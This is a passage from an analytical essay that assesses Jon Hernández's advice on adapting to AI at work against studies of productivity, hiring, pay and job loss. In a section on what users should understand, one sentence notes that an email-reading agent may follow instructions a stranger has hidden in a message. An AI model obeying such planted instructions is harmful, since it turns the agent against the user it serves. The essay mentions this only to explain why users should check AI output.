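Even in this optimistic forecast, eleven million people change occupation, which is a great deal of disruption. Demand for electricians is not enough to turn a 50-year-old claims handler in Ohio into one. Building data centres for AI also creates work, but few dismissed copywriters will move into construction, and much of that work ends when the buildings are finished.

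History is also less reassuring if Hernández is right about what AI can do. American farm workers could move to factories and offices because a combine harvester can't assemble a car or keep accounts. An AI that could do any computer-based job could also do most of the new computer-based jobs it helped create. People would have to find work that needs a body or that customers want a human to do. There could be plenty of both, but an accountant who became a care worker would probably earn less.

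How fast jobs disappear also matters. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, slowly enough that much of the change happened as farmers retired and their children chose other work. A change over two years would leave no time for that. McKinsey also assumes a slower change than Hernández does, since its estimate runs to 2035.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, doubts that the outcome is fixed. Ramírez (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, reports his view that technology companies are developing AI in a way that can destroy jobs and increase inequality. In his view, a company can build AI to help a nurse make better decisions or to replace the nurse, and governments can influence which it chooses. Hernández instead treats the arrival of AI as inevitable, so workers can decide only how soon they adapt.

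## What he tells workers and students to do

Hernández mostly advises people to take up AI early. He gave this advice by age group in his October 2026 interview with Morales, which opened with what a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old should do now.

### Advice for students, older workers and employees

Hernández told the 20-year-old to prepare for change and not to let the "backpack" of what they had already invested hold them back. He was thinking of people who had studied programming on their elders' advice. "They're right, we've screwed them," he said, adding that anger would do no good.

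Economists recommend ignoring sunk costs, meaning time and money that can't be recovered. By that reasoning, a student halfway through a computing degree should consider only what the remaining two years will bring her. But some of what she learned in the first two is still useful. For example, she can read a booking program written by an AI agent and see that it will sell the same seat twice. Hernández did not tell such students to drop out, and he does not seem to have said what they should study instead.

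Hernández asked the 45-year-old not to ignore AI and gave him two questions to consider: how does this affect me, and how do I profit from it? A payroll administrator who asks the first might realise that AI can already check timesheets, but that colleagues come to her in person when their pay is wrong. After asking the second, she might let AI check the timesheets and offer to manage the move to a new payroll system. The questions take an afternoon to answer and are useful even if his predicted dates are wrong by ten years.

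His advice not to hide AI from the boss is riskier to follow. Suppose an employee learns to use AI to finish in an hour a report that used to take her a day. If she keeps quiet, she gains the rest of the day. If she tells her boss, he may promote her, give her eight times as many reports or decide that the department has too many people. Hernández himself has told listeners that a boss who understood AI would already have replaced them. Secrecy has drawbacks too, since she may be pasting customers' data into a tool the firm has not approved, and she can't ask for a better one. Telling the boss is safest at a firm with more work than it can handle.

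### What fluency means in practice

Tecnalia put Hernández's idea of fluency in the headline of its September 2026 interview, saying that the future will belong to whoever directs AI best, not to whoever knows most about it. His most detailed advice on directing it comes from the podcast Roca Project. El Cronista reported that he mocked people who treat AI as "a monkey tied to the desk" and give it the tasks they don't want. He said people should make ChatGPT part of their daily workflow rather than delegate tasks to it, because "four eyes see more than two".

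Hernández now delegates a good deal. In early 2026 he built agents, which people build so that they can hand over whole tasks. El Cronista gives no date for the podcast, but the advice suits the chatbots of 2025 better than the agents of 2026.

An employee at a travel agency could use AI in all these ways. She could use a chatbot as a search engine, which Hernández warns against, and ask which vaccinations travellers need for Kenya. She could show it her reply to an angry customer and ask what the customer will object to, as she might ask a colleague. Or she could give an agent access to 300 hotel invoices and have it match them to the bookings and list any discrepancies.

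His warning about search is partly out of date. Chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, and Hernández himself recommended to Tecnalia that AI be used to read dozens of sources and write a report. A model can still give a wrong answer when it works from memory or misreads a page, so the employee should open the link about Kenya before she answers the customer.

Genbeta, rather than Hernández, adds that a user has to choose the right task, supply the data and review the result. In *Cómo reinventar tu trabajo con la IA, paso a paso*, from the Spanish business school IESE, Sandra Sieber (2025) similarly tells readers to delegate their usual tasks to AI and use it to reinvent their jobs.

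### Whether it helps to know how AI works

Hernández told Morales that trying to understand why the technology works is a waste of time, because it will work differently tomorrow. He is right about much of what people learn about AI. Someone who memorised clever phrasings for ChatGPT in 2023 has little use for them now, and an accountant doesn't need the mathematics of neural networks.

Other facts have been true of every generation of models since 2022. A language model generates likely text, so it can cite a law that sounds right but does not exist. It has no record of what was agreed in a phone call unless somebody supplies one. An agent that reads email may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. A user can learn all this in an hour, and then she knows where to look for mistakes.

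The employee can't check everything, so she needs to know where to look. Suppose the travel agency's agent gets six of the 300 invoices wrong and she checks 30 at random. Each wrong invoice has a 90% chance of being left out of her sample, so the chance that she misses all six is about 0.9⁶, or 53%. If she knows that the agent tends to mistake refunds for charges, she can check the refunds first and may catch all six.

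She also has to know the travel business. A study of programmers by He, Agarwal and colleagues, discussed below, cites research showing that it is still mainly experienced developers who can check and debug AI's output, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode this ability. This is a problem for a 20-year-old who takes Hernández's advice to mean that directing AI can replace learning a trade. Hernández may only have meant that people shouldn't put off using AI until they understand it, which is sensible. He teaches an introduction to language models in his master's degree, so he presumably thinks some knowledge of how they work is useful.

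### Moving to work that AI can't do

According to El Cronista, Hernández instead advised remote workers in his earlier interview with *20 minutos* to train in areas that are harder to automate and look for a "human differential". By November 2026, Hadad was summarising his message as learning to use AI and finding new ways to add value, which combines both pieces of advice.

A physiotherapist who uses AI to write up her notes follows both pieces of advice. A 45-year-old claims handler with two free evenings a week can learn to run agents or train as a nursing assistant, but probably not both. He should train as a nursing assistant if AI will soon do any remote job without help. But if insurers will need people to supervise AI for another 15 years, he should learn to run agents and keep his better salary. Even if he retrains, some skill with AI may help him earn a living in the meantime.

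Many American students are already avoiding computing. University enrolment in the subject fell in autumn 2026, and graduate programmes have shrunk faster than undergraduate ones.

Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. Stricter visa rules may also explain part of it, especially in graduate programmes, which depend heavily on foreign students. The fall doesn't show that the students are right. Many Americans gave up on computing after the dot-com crash of 2000, and within about a decade employers were competing for programmers again. AI could make this time different, but a student who enrols in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and has to guess what employers will want then.

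### Whether AI raises a worker's output

Hernández's advice assumes that workers who use AI get more done. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond tested this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that read customer chats and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled agents, while the best agents became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

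The tool had learned from the chats of the company's best agents, so it passed their habits on to everyone else. This helps new recruits, but it weakens the idea that AI gives a worker a personal advantage, because the tool narrowed the gap between colleagues. Agents also needed little skill to accept a suggested reply.

Programmers show a similar pattern with early tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

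*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for fluency. The researchers followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had announced that AI should double output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the program. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

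Output rose by only about 12% when a developer began to use AI, then kept rising with use and had doubled after roughly nine months. Junior and senior developers gained about equally. If practice produced the gain, Hernández is right that people should start early, because a colleague who starts nine months later can't catch up in a weekend. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and the models also improved during those months. The company was also an unusually favourable place to learn, because it paid for the tools and set no limit on their use.

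Because of the extra code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, so quality had not visibly suffered by April 2026.

A larger study suggests that most of the extra code never reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. MIT Sloan reported that software releases rose by only 30%.

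The economists blame the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and testing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At that value, if AI's price halved relative to that of human labour, a producer would use only about 19% more AI per hour of human work, because 2^0.25 is about 1.19. A programmer who produces nearly three times as many commits therefore isn't worth three times as much to her employer. She might benefit more from using AI on whatever is delaying the release.

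### Whether employers reward AI skills

Some employers already require workers to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Both are technology companies, but Hernández says employers in general will do the same. In Spain, Mateos found that employers wanted young people who think critically and can use AI to solve real business problems.

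Recruiters also favour applicants with AI skills, according to an experiment by Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026). They showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,700 recruiters in Britain and the United States. Listing AI skills raised an applicant's chance of an interview by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points, and partly or wholly made up for being older or having less education. The effect was strongest for office assistants and weaker for graphic designers. Because the researchers invented the CVs, they could rule out the possibility that applicants with AI skills were better in other ways. The result is encouraging for Hernández's 45-year-old, although the recruiters didn't have to hire anyone they chose.

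The figures on pay are larger and less reliable. Qué!'s *La IA parte el mercado laboral en dos velocidades* (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC had found that jobs requiring AI skills paid 62% more than others and were growing eight times faster. But some of those jobs may involve building AI systems, work that already paid well before ChatGPT. A receptionist who takes a course in AI agents is unlikely to get a 62% raise. In the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, ordinary workers who used chatbots in 2023 and 2024 earned no more as a result.

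Skills don't help anyone get a job that a company has decided not to fill. El Español's *El empleo ante la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported in August that 22% of companies were freezing entry-level hiring because of AI, although only 20% were getting real value from the technology. A skilled 20-year-old may beat other applicants for one of the remaining vacancies, but another applicant then misses out on the job.

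### When everyone has the advantage

An advantage over other people disappears once they have it too. Suppose ten workers in an office each write ten reports a month, 100 in total, and AI lets anyone who learns to use it write 20. At first only one worker learns. She writes 20 reports and eight colleagues write the other 80, so the office no longer needs the tenth worker, but her own job is safe, as Hernández would expect.

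Then the other nine learn it too. If clients still want 100 reports, the office needs only five workers at 20 reports each, and the other five lose their jobs despite having learned it. If cheaper reports lead clients to order 200, the office needs all ten. The number of jobs holds steady only if demand grows as fast as each worker's output.

Software gives some idea of how demand responds when programmers can write apps faster. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Demand in other trades may respond more, or more slowly.

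Hernández would probably reply with what he told Morales about the printing press, that whoever adopts first does so "with a competitive advantage". Adopting first could still help a worker after everyone else has caught up. By then, the first person in the office to adopt AI may have become its manager, or have left with her best clients to start her own business.

But he does not say how long the head start lasts. Not everyone can have one, and each listener who follows his advice shortens it for the others. Planeta already wrote in May, in its press sheet for his book, that knowing how to use AI was "no longer an advantage".

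Translators may have reached that point. *The impact of generative AI on work*, an article by Félix Hernández Rojas for the telephone company Telefónica, cites a friend of his, an editor, who says publishers still hire their usual translators but now assume they use AI and expect the work sooner. Translators who refuse to use it may lose their clients, and those who use it have to work faster, so fluency can be necessary for keeping a job without making the job any better. Jon Hernández has no advice for the five people in the office who learned to use AI and lost their jobs anyway.
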